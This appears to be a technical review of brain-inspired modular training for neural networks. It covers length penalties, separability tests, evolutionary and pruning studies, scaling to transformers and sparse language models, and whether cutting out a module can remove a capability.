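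$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{j,k} w_{jk}^2\,|h_j|^{\alpha}$$

where w_jk is the weight from hidden neuron j to output k, and σ sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0, this is just an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. An L2 penalty doesn't change when one rotates the activity so that each neuron carries a mixture of signals, so it gives no reason to keep signals apart.

With α = 1, mixing signals across neurons can increase the error. Suppose the network has to pass on two signals, u and v, only one of which is active at a time. If each has its own neuron, the extra error when u is active is σ²|u|. If the two neurons instead carry (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, both are active and each feeds both outputs, and the extra error is about 1.41 times as large. The advantage of separate neurons depends on the inputs being sparse. For denser inputs, Qian and colleagues found that modular wiring depended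 on nonlinear neurons, and a linear network with α = 2 stayed mixed.

They then replaced the noise with a penalty of the same form, the product of squared outgoing weights and activity, summed over all layers. This also produced modular wiring. So distance isn't necessary for modules, at least on a task made up of four unrelated problems, but the experiment can't rule out that it's useful.

Qian and colleagues also report that L1 gave sparse but non-modular wiring in a simpler network, which had 32 linear hidden neurons and only had to copy four inputs to four outputs. But the best L1 solution to this task is perfectly modular, so the result does not clearly support BIMT's premise that L1 is not enough. Copying one input through one hidden neuron takes an incoming and an outgoing weight whose product is 1, so their absolute values add up to at least 2. The smallest possible total for four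 inputs is therefore 8, and a network reaches it only if each input has a hidden neuron to itself. This leaves four separate circuits and 28 idle neurons. Either training stopped short of this solution, or the idle neurons made the result look non-modular.

Idle neurons are a problem for the researchers' measure of modularity in the deeper networks. Before looking for clusters, they rescale each neuron's incoming weights to the same total size, so an idle neuron with tiny, random weights counts as much as a useful one. They acknowledge that L1's sparsity makes the measure unstable. It may therefore understate the modularity of sparse networks, whereas Q tends to overstate it.

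The noise account helps explain one of Filan and colleagues' findings. Dropout made their networks more clusterable, though they had thought it might do the opposite because it encourages each neuron to rely on many others. Qian and colleagues point out that dropout, which switches a neuron off with probability p, is a form of noise with variance ph², corresponding to α = 2. In their experiments, dropout with p = 0.05 also promoted modular wiring.

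### A fair test of the length penalty

A fair test would train networks under four regimes:

- plain L1;
- L1 with length weighting but no swaps;
- L1 with the same set of lengths, shuffled once among the connections in each layer before training;
- full BIMT.

Shuffling the lengths controls for tie-breaking. Some connections are still penalised less than others, in exactly the same proportions, but the penalty no longer favours connections between nearby neurons. If shuffled lengths do as well as true lengths, geometry has contributed nothing.

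A fair test would train networks in each regime at several values of λ, prune them all to the same number of connections, and compare only those with about the same loss. This would remove the doubt about whether the L1 penalty in the baseline was strong enough.

Every network also needs its own baselines for Q. Shuffling the weights within each layer corrects for sparsity and layering, but it spreads weight onto idle neurons, so it is a poor baseline for L1 and BIMT networks. A second shuffle should therefore keep the total weight at each neuron roughly fixed.

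Q needs one more correction for BIMT, because short connections alone can raise it, as in the ring. The expected weight between two neurons could be changed from k_i k_j/2m to k_i k_j f(d), where f(d) is fitted to the network and describes how connection weight falls with distance d. For the ring of 12, drawn as a circle, the expected weight then equals the actual weight for every pair, so the score drops to zero. A network with real boundaries would still score above zero, because some of its neighbouring neurons would be unconnected. Applying BIMT's swaps to the L1 networks after training would give them a comparable layout.

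The permutation task is the best place to start because BIMT gains most over L1 there without losing accuracy. If the gain disappears at equal sparsity, the modules come from sparsity. If the gain remains but true lengths do no better than shuffled ones, unequal penalties are enough to produce it. If true lengths do better but the modularity score vanishes after the correction for distance, BIMT produces local wiring without modules. Only a gain that remains after all three checks would show that penalizing length creates modules. Liu and colleagues report that their experiments usually take minutes on a laptop processor. With five values of λ and ten seeds per regime, the test needs 200 networks, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes each.

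## Do the modules come from the training or from the tasks?

Even a fair test of the length penalty would not show how much of the structure came from the task. If a task consists of two unrelated problems, neither output needs connections between the parts of the network that solve them. Any method that removes useless weights, whether plain L1, pruning or BIMT, should remove those connections and leave two modules. The resulting diagram would be correct, but weak evidence for the method that produced it.

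This worry is slightly overstated, because whether a weight is useless depends on the solution the network has learned. A network can mix two signals in one layer and separate them in the next, a solution that uses every weight. Before a method can remove the cross-connections, it has to steer training toward a solution that doesn't use them. The questions are how much steering that takes and whether connection length has anything to do with it.

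### How a function can split

*KAN 2.0*, from August 2024, defines several ways a function can split into parts and gives a derivative test for each. In the table, the inputs x₁ to xₖ form one group and the rest form the other.

| Property | Form of the function | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Additive separability | f = g(x₁, …, xₖ) + h(xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ) | ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = 0 whenever xᵢ and xⱼ are in different groups |
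| Generalised separability | f = F(g + h), with g and h as above | (∂f/∂xᵢ)/(∂f/∂xⱼ), for inputs in different groups, is a function of the first group times a function of the second |
| Generalised symmetry | f = g(h(x₁, …, xₖ), xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ) | The direction of the gradient with respect to x₁, …, xₖ does not depend on the other inputs |

A product g × h also counts as separable, because taking the logarithm of |f| turns it into a sum. Each property in the table implies the ones below it.

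The test for additive separability uses the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. A small example is

$$f = x_1x_2 + x_3^2, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

All the entries that link x₃ to x₁ or x₂ are zero, so x₃ separates from the other two inputs. The entry that links x₁ and x₂ is 1, so those two stay together.

Once this function is squared, the Hessian no longer shows the split, because the second derivative of f² with respect to x₁ and x₃ is 4x₂x₃, which is not zero. But the ratio of the first derivatives is x₂/(2x₃), a function of one group times a function of the other, so f² still has generalised separability. The function x₁x₂(x₁x₂ + x₃) fails both tests. Its gradient with respect to x₁ and x₂ is (2x₁x₂ + x₃) times the vector (x₂, x₁), so changing x₃ can change the gradient's length or reverse it, but can't otherwise change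 its direction. This function has only generalised symmetry, because x₁ and x₂ affect its value only through their product.

By these definitions, all the formulas Liu and colleagues tested BIMT on are separable. Every output that depends on more than one input is either a sum of separate terms or a simple function of such a sum, like the cube of x₁ + x₃.

*KAN 2.0* applied these tests to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and multilayer perceptrons trained on two formulas, and the tests found the correct structure in both kinds of network once they had trained for long enough. The tests can therefore show that a formula separates even if the perceptron trained on it is not organized into modules. BIMT also shows which neurons compute each part.

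The derivative tests can also give wrong results. For sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²), both networks at first appeared to separate all three variables, although x₂ and x₃ belong together. *KAN 2.0* warns that results can depend on the random seed and the threshold for counting a derivative as zero, and that networks are trained to match a function's values, not its second derivatives. For example, adding 0.01 sin((x₁ + x₃)/0.01) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its mixed second derivative by up to 100.

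### The retina task

Researchers have tested for modules on separable tasks since at least 2005, when Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used an artificial retina with eight pixels. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) reused their retina. Certain patterns on the left four pixels count as an object, and so do slightly different patterns on the right four. The network has to report whether both sides contain an object. This task has generalised separability, since one can score each side 0 or 1 and check whether the scores add up to 2.

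Clune and colleagues evolved networks instead of training them by gradient descent. They started with 1,000 random networks, tested each on all 256 patterns, and let the better ones produce more copies with random mutations. They continued this for 25,000 generations and repeated the experiment 50 times. In one version, they selected networks for performance alone. In the other, they also favoured a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, but considered it only a quarter of the time. Before measuring lengths, they moved the hidden neurons to the positions that minimised the cost, which serves the same purpose as BIMT's swaps.

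| Result | Performance alone | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Best division puts left and right inputs in different groups | 0% of trials | 56% |
| Separate neurons give the exact answer for each side | 0% of trials | 39% |

The connection cost clearly mattered, because networks given the same task without it never split into left and right. Clune and colleagues also searched for good networks at every combination of connection cost and modularity, and found perfect ones throughout the range, so the task permits modular solutions but doesn't require them. Low cost went together with high modularity only among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs.

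When Clune and colleagues penalized the number of connections instead of their length, the networks were again significantly more modular and more accurate than networks selected for performance alone. They call the results qualitatively similar to those with the length penalty, though they don't report a direct test between the two. Penalizing the number of connections favors sparsity but ignores geometry, so the study, which helped inspire BIMT, suggests that pressure for sparsity is enough to produce modules on a task like this.

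Two further controls support the result. Replacing the connection cost with a random number did not have the same effect, so a second objective alone isn't enough. Randomising the positions of the inputs left Q at 0.35, not significantly different from before, so the modularity didn't depend on the layout of the retina.

A more troubling result comes from a control with a supposedly non-modular task, detecting whether any four pixels were on. The connection cost still raised Q, though to a lower level than on the original task. Sparse networks such as trees and rings can have a high Q without having separate parts, so the rise need not reflect the task. Clune and colleagues also found that among randomly generated networks, those with lower connection costs tended to be more modular, regardless of performance.

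The control is also more modular than it seems. The number of pixels that are on is the left count plus the right count, so the control has generalised separability, like the original task. But each half must pass on a number from 0 to 4 instead of a single yes or no. Clune and colleagues call the control non-modular because it needs information from all eight pixels, but the original task does too.

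### Finding the split without a length penalty

In a second experiment, Clune and colleagues evolved networks to solve five separate exclusive-or problems, with ten inputs and five outputs in total. (Exclusive or is 1 when its two inputs differ.) Networks evolved with a connection cost formed separate modules in nearly every trial, while those evolved for performance alone almost never did.

*KAN 2.0* uses what appears to be the same problem, which it calls multitask parity, to test auto_swap, a procedure for swapping neurons after training. The swaps revealed the five modules in both a Kolmogorov–Arnold network and a perceptron, although the modules in the Kolmogorov–Arnold network were simpler. Swaps don't change any weights, so the modules must have existed before the neurons were moved. Each pair of inputs was already side by side, and the pairs were in the same order as the outputs,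 so only hidden neurons had to move.

The other test was hierarchical majority voting. Nine bits form three groups of three, each group takes a majority vote, and the output is the majority of the three results. The Kolmogorov–Arnold network showed this structure even before any swaps, and swapping only tidied the diagram. The perceptron's structure remained unclear after swapping, and only its first layer of weights gave some indication of which inputs belonged together. Swapping neurons can't make the structure clear if the network has spread each group's vote over many of them.

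Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, deal with this problem by pruning neurons as well as connections. Their method uses neither positions nor a length penalty:

1. Train the network, remove the hidden neurons that matter least to the loss, and retrain. Repeat this until the network can no longer match its original accuracy.
2. Go back to the last network that did, and continue with smaller steps until removing even one more neuron hurts.
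3. Do the same with individual connections, removing the smallest weights first.
4. Group the neurons in each layer by which later neurons they can reach, then merge groups in neighbouring layers if most of their connections run between them.

Pruning neurons before connections can change the result. In one test, a correct solution needs three intermediate values in one layer and two in the next, which 16 outputs share. Pruning connections alone usually reduced the second layer to two important neurons but didn't reduce the first to three. Pruning neurons and then connections reduced both layers to the correct number.

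Patil and colleagues also trained networks to label two handwritten digits placed side by side. They varied the width, depth and random seed over 36 trials, and 33 produced two completely separate modules with a validation accuracy of at least 99%. This is strong evidence that a network doesn't need a length penalty to reveal a clean split. If a BIMT network separated two such digits, that would not show that BIMT caused the separation.

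Harder tasks gave weaker results. In one, the network received two digits from 0 to 7 and computed three logical functions of their binary codes. Patil and colleagues usually found the three output modules, but found the two input modules reliably only in deeper networks. They could rarely assign the neurons in the middle layers to either. The method is also slow, because every round of pruning requires another full training run. For example, removing 20% of the remaining connections at a time would take 21 rounds to get down to 1%. It also needs tuning, since Patil and colleagues used different clustering thresholds for the logical functions and the digits.

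### Separable tasks that leave networks mixed

Ordinary training often doesn't produce modules even when the task is separable, so a separable task isn't enough on its own. Patil and colleagues trained nine networks on a task in which two outputs depended only on x₁ and x₂, and two others only on x₃ and x₄. To measure how strongly each input was connected to each output, they multiplied the absolute weights along every path between the two and added up the products. Connections within each half of the task were significantly stronger than those between the halves in the three networks with one hidden layer, but not in the six deeper ones. Because the absolute values hide any cancellation between paths, the deeper networks could still give the right answers without the split showing in their wiring.

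Evolution experiments suggest the same. Clune and colleagues report that, in the earlier work on the retina, networks with a fixed goal did not become modular. Modules appeared when the goal kept changing but always combined the same subproblems, such as detecting an object on both sides and later on either side. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) studies such changing goals mathematically. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that networks without a connection cost did not become hierarchical even on hierarchical tasks, while networks with a cost became both modular and hierarchical.

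The way weights change can also determine whether modules form. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (2013) represents both the goal and the evolving structures as matrices. With modular goals, mutations that multiplied matrix entries by random numbers led to modular structures, while mutations that added random numbers did not. This is probably because multiplication barely changes an entry that is already near zero, so small entries tend to stay small, while addition keeps pushing them away from zero. The learning algorithm may matter for length penalties too, since Clune and colleagues note that a later study failed to reproduce Jacobs and Jordan's 1992 result with other algorithms.

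Separate wiring also doesn't guarantee separate functions. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) reports an earlier version of the two-digit experiment. By two of its three measures, the modules did not specialise even at a Q of 0.49.

### When mixing is cheaper

A modular solution doesn't always minimize a network's activity and weights, even when the variables it encodes are unrelated. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives exactly when it does for a simple kind of network. The network must encode several variables in linear neurons and reconstruct them perfectly, and no neuron's activity may be negative. The best network has the smallest sum of squared activity and squared weights.

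Suppose two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, each range from −1 to 1 with an average of zero. A neuron that encodes only s₁ has to add a constant of 1 to keep its activity from going negative, and so does a neuron that encodes only s₂. These constants add 1² + 1² = 2 to the energy. In a mixed neuron with activity s₁ + s₂ + b, the s₁ and s₂ terms contribute as much energy as they do in the two separate neurons combined, so any difference in total energy comes from the constants. The constant b must be large enough to keep the activity from going negative when s₁ + s₂ is at its lowest.

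If the data fill the whole square, s₁ and s₂ are sometimes both −1. Then b is 2 and adds 4 to the energy, so separate neurons use less energy than mixing. If the data fill only the diamond where |s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 1, the variables are still uncorrelated and each still reaches −1, but their sum never falls below −1. Then b is 1 and adds only 1, so mixing uses less energy.

Under the full theorem, the best representation for data like these is modular exactly when the region spanned by the data encloses a circle of radius 1. The square encloses this circle, but the diamond doesn't. Correlations turn the circle into an ellipse. Removing a single extreme data point can change the best representation from modular to mixed, as Dorrell and colleagues confirmed in an experiment.

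The same reasoning applies to signals over time. Dorrell and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent network should mix two oscillations in the same neurons if one frequency is a whole multiple of the other. For example, cos 2t is 1 whenever cos t is −1, so the two are never at their lowest together. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the signals eventually come close to every combination of values, and separate neurons are better.

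Dorrell and colleagues then trained nonlinear networks to report which region of an image contained a single lit pixel and where in that region the pixel was. The hidden neurons separated the two answers when training penalized activity and weights and activity could not be negative, but not without these constraints. Removing extreme combinations of the two answers from the training data made the neurons increasingly mix them. Correlations that left the extreme combinations in place had a smaller effect, even when they made the two answers as informative about each other as the removals did.

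The network had to compute the same thing throughout, so whether modules form depends on the range of the training data as well as the task's formula. The inputs for BIMT's formulas cover every corner of their range, which is the most favourable case for modules in this theory. However, the theory concerns squared activity, while BIMT penalises absolute weights, so it doesn't predict how BIMT would respond to missing corners.

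### The case for tasks with known answers

Separable tasks are still a fair place to start. If BIMT couldn't separate two unrelated formulas, nobody should trust its diagram of a network whose structure is unknown. Liu and colleagues also didn't tell their networks which inputs belonged together. *KAN 2.0* includes a function, called module, that removes all connections between groups the user names, whereas BIMT has to discover the groups. The failures of ordinary training show that this isn't trivial.

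Finding a split can also be useful in itself, even on an easy task, because someone who doesn't yet know the formula learns how its variables separate. *KAN 2.0* uses the formula qvB/m, in which the four variables interact only through multiplication. A first network fits the data, and the derivative tests detect that the variables separate. A second network then has that structure built in, which leaves only functions of one variable to identify.

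However, such tests measure only whether a method finds modules that exist. They can't reveal how often it produces modules where there are none.

### Controls that would tell the difference

Researchers have already run several suitable controls, but with other methods.

| Control | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated inputs or mixed outputs | Penalty on weights and activity (Qian and colleagues) | Modules in most layers, with mixing confined to one layer |
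| Random labels | Ordinary training and pruning (Filan and colleagues) | Networks that memorised the labels were about as clusterable as those trained on pictures of clothing |
| Supposedly non-modular target | Evolution with connection cost (Clune and colleagues) | Q rose anyway, but less than on a modular task |
| Increasing overlap between subtasks | Pruning (Patil and colleagues) | Correct input modules became rarer |
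| Missing corners in the data | Activity and weight penalties (Dorrell and colleagues) | Neurons became more mixed |

Rotating the inputs makes a task's split into independent parts harder to see but doesn't remove it. Replacing x and y with x + y and x − y would do this for the navigating agents. Suppose the outputs are x₁² and x₂², but the network receives only u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and u₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Each output then depends on both inputs, but the network can still recover x₁ and x₂ in the first layer and keep them separate afterwards. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian and colleagues ran this kind of test on their task with four independent functions by rotating two of the four inputs through 45 degrees. The first layer of weights formed three modules, one of which handled both rotated inputs, and the later layers formed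 four. When they mixed two of the outputs instead, the network kept four modules until the last layer and did the mixing only there.

This test is much harder than separating inputs that arrive already separated, but BIMT might pass it too. The experimenter has to choose a formula that changes under rotation, unlike x₁² + x₂², which equals u₁² + u₂².

Qian and colleagues also found that the number of examples needed for modules to form grew exponentially with the number of separate inputs, D. Their explanation is that the network needs enough nearby examples to tell that an output doesn't respond to a given input. They estimate that the number of examples needed is proportional to D(L/Δx)^D, where L is the width of the data's range and Δx is the distance over which the function is nearly linear. If L/Δx is 4, going from two inputs to four multiplies the requirement by 32. A method can therefore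 miss the modules of a separable task if it has too few examples.

A truly entangled target should not split into separate parts, even after its inputs are rotated. This rules out all purely quadratic formulas, since a suitable rotation turns any of them into a sum of separate squares. A cubic formula with random coefficients for every product of three inputs would be a better choice. If BIMT produced as tidy a diagram for it as for the separable formulas, the tidiness would come from the penalty.

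Random labels can test the same thing on the algorithmic tasks. For permutations, one could replace the true answers with a random Latin square, a table in which every answer appears once in each row and column. This keeps the same inputs and outputs and the balance of the answers, but almost certainly destroys the group structure. The network could only memorise the table, so the comparison should use accuracy on the training pairs. Modularity scores can stay high even with random labels, as they did for the networks that memorised them in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*.

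None of the eight tasks on which Liu and colleagues scored modularity plays this role, and the scores they report don't correspond to how separable the tasks are. Compared with training without a penalty, BIMT raised Q by 0.37 on formula (a), which splits into two detached parts, and by 0.39 on formula (b), which can't be split this way.

Tasks with adjustable coupling would be the most informative. One could ask a network to compute

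$$y_1 = x_1x_2 + \varepsilon x_3, \qquad y_2 = x_3x_4 + \varepsilon x_1$$

and increase ε from zero. At ε = 0 the two halves are independent, and for any other value they aren't. BIMT will probably draw them as separate for a while anyway, because its penalty keeps weak connections at zero. Suppose a single direct connection of weight w had to supply the term εx₃, with x₃ uniform between −1 and 1. The squared error from that term would be (ε − w)²/3, so the gradient at w = 0 has size 2ε/3. With λ = 0.01 and the longest connection in the formula experiments (2.1), the weight stays at zero until ε exceeds about 0.03. With the shortest connection (0.1), the limit is 0.0015. BIMT could therefore report two independent modules for a task that has weakly coupled parts, and whether it did so could depend on where the neurons happened to be.

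## Can the method be applied to transformers and large models?

Liu and colleagues used a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, for only one of their eight tasks. They trained a tiny one with BIMT, and only some parts of the method carried over easily. They left language models to future work, asking whether fine-tuning one with BIMT would make it easier to interpret.

### Which weights, and which swaps?

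A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in its input sequence. Attention layers move information between positions, and small multilayer perceptrons process each position separately. Both kinds of layer read from the stream and add their results to it.

Liu and colleagues penalise every trained matrix that multiplies a vector: the matrices of the perceptrons, the embedding and unembedding matrices, and the query, key, value and projection matrices of the attention layers. They don't penalise comparing queries with keys, applying the softmax, or adding to the residual stream, because these steps have no trained weights.

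Swaps are harder to apply to transformers because they must leave the network's function unchanged. An attention layer contains one or more heads, which work independently. How much a head draws from another position depends on a sum of products, each multiplying a query neuron by its matching key neuron. Reordering these pairs within a head doesn't change the sum, but moving a pair to another head would change both heads' sums, and so what they attend to. Liu and colleagues therefore swap neurons only within a head, although two whole heads in the same layer can also change places.

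The residual stream is more restrictive. The fifth output of every layer is added to the fifth number in the stream, so a swap in the stream has to apply to every layer that reads from it or writes to it, and all these layers must share the same order. For example, one layer might combine numbers 1 and 2, and 3 and 4; a second might combine 1 and 3, and 2 and 4; and a third might combine 1 and 4, and 2 and 3. Together they use all six possible pairs, but a row of four has only three pairs of neighbours, so any order leaves three of the pairs apart. Such conflicts are more likely in models with more layers.

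Liu and colleagues also removed LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Their only stated reason is that normalising features contradicts the goal of sparsity. For example, LayerNorm turns the list 4, 0, 0, 0 into roughly 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, so three inactive neurons become active.

There is a second problem, which the paper doesn't mention. LayerNorm gives the same output if all its inputs are ten times smaller. If it precedes every layer that reads the residual stream, training can lower the penalty by shrinking all the weights that write to the stream by the same factor, without changing the network's function or removing any connections.

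Removing LayerNorm worked with two layers, but larger transformers generally need some form of normalisation to train stably. Existing language models have normalisation built in, so fine-tuning one with BIMT would run into both problems.

### Learning a slope from one example

The transformer's task is to infer a rule from a single example. It receives x₁, y₁ and x, where y₁ = wx₁ for some slope w, and has to predict y = wx. The slope changes from one sequence to the next, so the network can't store it in its weights. The right answer is

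$$y = \frac{y_1}{x_1}\,x$$

The network has two blocks, one attention head per layer and a 32-dimensional residual stream. In the main text, Liu and colleagues say they sampled the slope from between 1 and 3 and the inputs from between −1 and 1, but in the appendix they give the input range as 1 to 3. The appendix is probably right, because they say they kept x₁ away from zero, which the main text's range includes.

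Liu and colleagues report in their journal article that the average loss rose from 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ with BIMT. The typical error therefore rose from 0.009 to 0.013, which is still small. The network's modularity score was the lowest BIMT reached on any of the eight tasks.

The connectivity graph, which shows only the last block, makes the active neurons easy to see. Liu and colleagues looked for the slope in the residual stream. Several neurons were correlated with it, but none determined it alone. Two pairs, neurons 8 and 9 and neurons 11 and 19, encoded it jointly and non-linearly.

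This evidence that the network computes a slope is weaker than it sounds. Two neurons that carried copies of x₁ and y₁ would also encode w jointly and non-linearly, because w is y₁/x₁. The single-neuron correlations would look the same too: if x₁ lies between 1 and 3 and the slope between −1 and 1, y₁ alone has a correlation of 0.96 with the slope. A better test would give the network two examples with the same slope, such as (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). Neurons that encode only the slope would respond identically to both, while neurons that copy the inputs would not.

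In a second experiment, the inputs ranged from −1 to 1, so x₁ could be close to zero. Predictions were good except when x₁ was near zero, because the formula divides by x₁, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in y₁. When x₁ is 0.05, an error of 0.01 in y₁ becomes an error of up to 0.2 in the prediction. An ordinary transformer should have the same difficulty, but Liu and colleagues describe only the BIMT network here, so we can't tell whether the penalty made it worse.

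### What would swaps cost in a large model?

A round of swaps involves evaluating about n × k × L exchanges in a network with L layers of n neurons, where k neurons are selected in each layer. A small network with n = 100, k = 30 and L = 3 has 9,000 exchanges per round. With the same k, a network with n = 4,096 and L = 32, roughly the dimensions of a language model with several billion weights, has about 3.9 million.

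Swapping neurons should add little to the arithmetic of training. Evaluating one exchange requires summing 8,192 terms at this width, for the neurons in the layers before and after. A whole round then takes about 32 billion terms. Passing one token (a word or part of a word) through such a model takes about 6 billion multiplications, so a round takes about as much arithmetic as processing five tokens. Training processes far more tokens than that in the 200 steps between rounds. The estimate leaves out the shared order of the residual stream and the time spent moving data, so the real overhead may be larger. Liu and colleagues list possible overhead from swapping among the method's limitations.

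The bigger difficulty is that k = 30 covers 30% of a layer of 100 neurons but only 0.7% of a layer of 4,096. Trying each neuron once would take 137 rounds, or more than 27,000 training steps, and the method wouldn't do this because it always selects the neurons with the largest total weights. Selecting 30% of each layer would raise the number of exchanges to about 161 million per round, which may still be feasible. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that layer-by-layer swaps can't repair a bad global layout, and searching each layer more thoroughly wouldn't change that.

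Liu and colleagues also concede that connectivity graphs are useful only for small networks. Two layers of 4,096 neurons have 16.8 million connections between them. If training removed all but one in a thousand, the graph would still have nearly 17,000 lines between those layers. They suggest that scaling up may require hierarchy, with complicated modules divided into simpler ones. They would also have to deal with the graphs changing with the random seed.

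### Can the neurons move continuously instead?

Swaps are needed because BIMT's neurons occupy fixed places. An obvious alternative is to treat the positions as trainable numbers and let gradient descent move them. If neuron p sits at x_p, the connection cost changes with its position at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \ell_w}{\partial x_p} = \sum_r |w_{rp}|\,\mathrm{sign}(x_p - x_r)$$

where r runs over the neurons it connects to. Each neuron moves toward its partners, and nothing pushes it away. If all the neurons can move, the cheapest arrangement puts them all at the same x. Every connection then has the same length, and BIMT becomes plain L1. BIMT's fixed places prevent this collapse, so a continuous method needs some other reason for neurons to stay apart.

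In *Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions* (Erb, Boccato and colleagues, 2025), the size of each weight is one divided by the distance between the two neurons it connects, and each neuron has a trained sign that applies to all its outputs. Neurons that should interact weakly therefore have to be far apart. A network with 2,048 hidden neurons needs 10,576 trained parameters instead of about 1.6 million.

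On handwritten digits, this network reached 92.2% accuracy. An ordinary network with about as many trained parameters, but only 14 hidden neurons, reached 94.3%, and one with 2,048 hidden neurons reached 97.5%. Geometry helps explain the lower accuracy. Suppose neurons p and q both connect to r with weights of size 1, and p also connects to s with a weight of size 1. The distance from q to s is then at most 3, so q must connect to s with a weight of size at least 1/3, even if that connection isn't useful. In a BIMT network, training could set that weight to zero. Erb and colleagues have to prune connections to get zeros, but they found that their network withstood heavy pruning well.

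Mészáros and colleagues instead let distance determine how long a signal takes to arrive, so placing neurons far apart can be useful. With 128 hidden neurons in a plane, they train 256 coordinates rather than 16,384 separate delays and get similar accuracy. But their distance-scaled penalty applies only to the weights and never moves a neuron directly, so their method doesn't replace BIMT's swaps either.

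Neither study involved language. Liu and colleagues went on to recurrent networks in *Growing Brains*, not to larger transformers, and *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (June 2026) also penalised distance in recurrent networks. A limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no language model trained with length-weighted penalties. The search did not cover language models that arrange their units in space by other means, so such a model may exist.

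### Sparse language models without positions

Researchers have taken sparsity further without giving neurons positions or penalising the length of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used this approach at OpenAI to train small language models on Python code, described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Most had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

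Gao and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which rescales a list of numbers without subtracting the mean, so zeros stay zero. This solves only the first of BIMT's two problems with normalisation. The second doesn't arise for them because they limit the number of weights, which shrinking the weights doesn't reduce. It would still affect a penalty on weight size, like BIMT's.

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed well when every other node was frozen at its average activity. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with nearly all its weights nonzero) that predicted code equally well.

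One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals. The first marks any opening quote, and the second is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

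A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The full model and dense models of similar ability both failed in this way. This is much better evidence than a tidy diagram, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake that nobody had built into the search. However, they hand-picked the three circuits they studied because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. On more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

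Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. However, widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits easier to interpret.

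Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights in these models have a describable role across all kinds of text, rather than only on one task. They set a weight to zero, collected the positions where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those positions. The rule passes if it applies to at most half of all positions, restoring the weight only where it applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights whose rule passed on new text. The stricter test uses ten separate samples and requires a reliably high average.

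| Model | Training text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori (2026) | simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori (2026) | simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models from Drori make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparsity raises the share of weights that pass the stricter test about sixfold, but only doubles the share that pass the easier one. Part of the difference between the models may arise because weights with tiny effects are hard to score and are more common in dense models. However, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report the same ordering of the models among weights of similar impact. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights fail the stricter test.

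These models would be a good place to try length weighting. In each matrix, one could keep the weights that are largest relative to their length, instead of simply the largest. The number of nonzero weights would stay the same, and shrinking a whole matrix would not affect which weights survive, so the method could keep its normalisation. If circuits became smaller at the same prediction loss, the improvement could not be due to fewer nonzero weights.

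## Can a capability be removed by cutting out a module?

A developer might want to delete the module behind an unwanted ability and release the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues believe that interpretable networks will make AI more controllable, but they deleted modules only to measure how much the modules matter. Whether deleting a module would work as a safety measure depends on what its neurons share with the others.

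### What removal requires

Deleting a module removes a capability if the network loses the target ability, keeps its other abilities, and can't quickly relearn the lost one. Relearning matters because anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. A network that does badly on a task may still contain nearly everything the task needs, in which case a little training restores the ability. The natural baseline is a network that never learned the ability. If the cut network relearns it no faster than the baseline learns it, the cut left nothing that helps with relearning.

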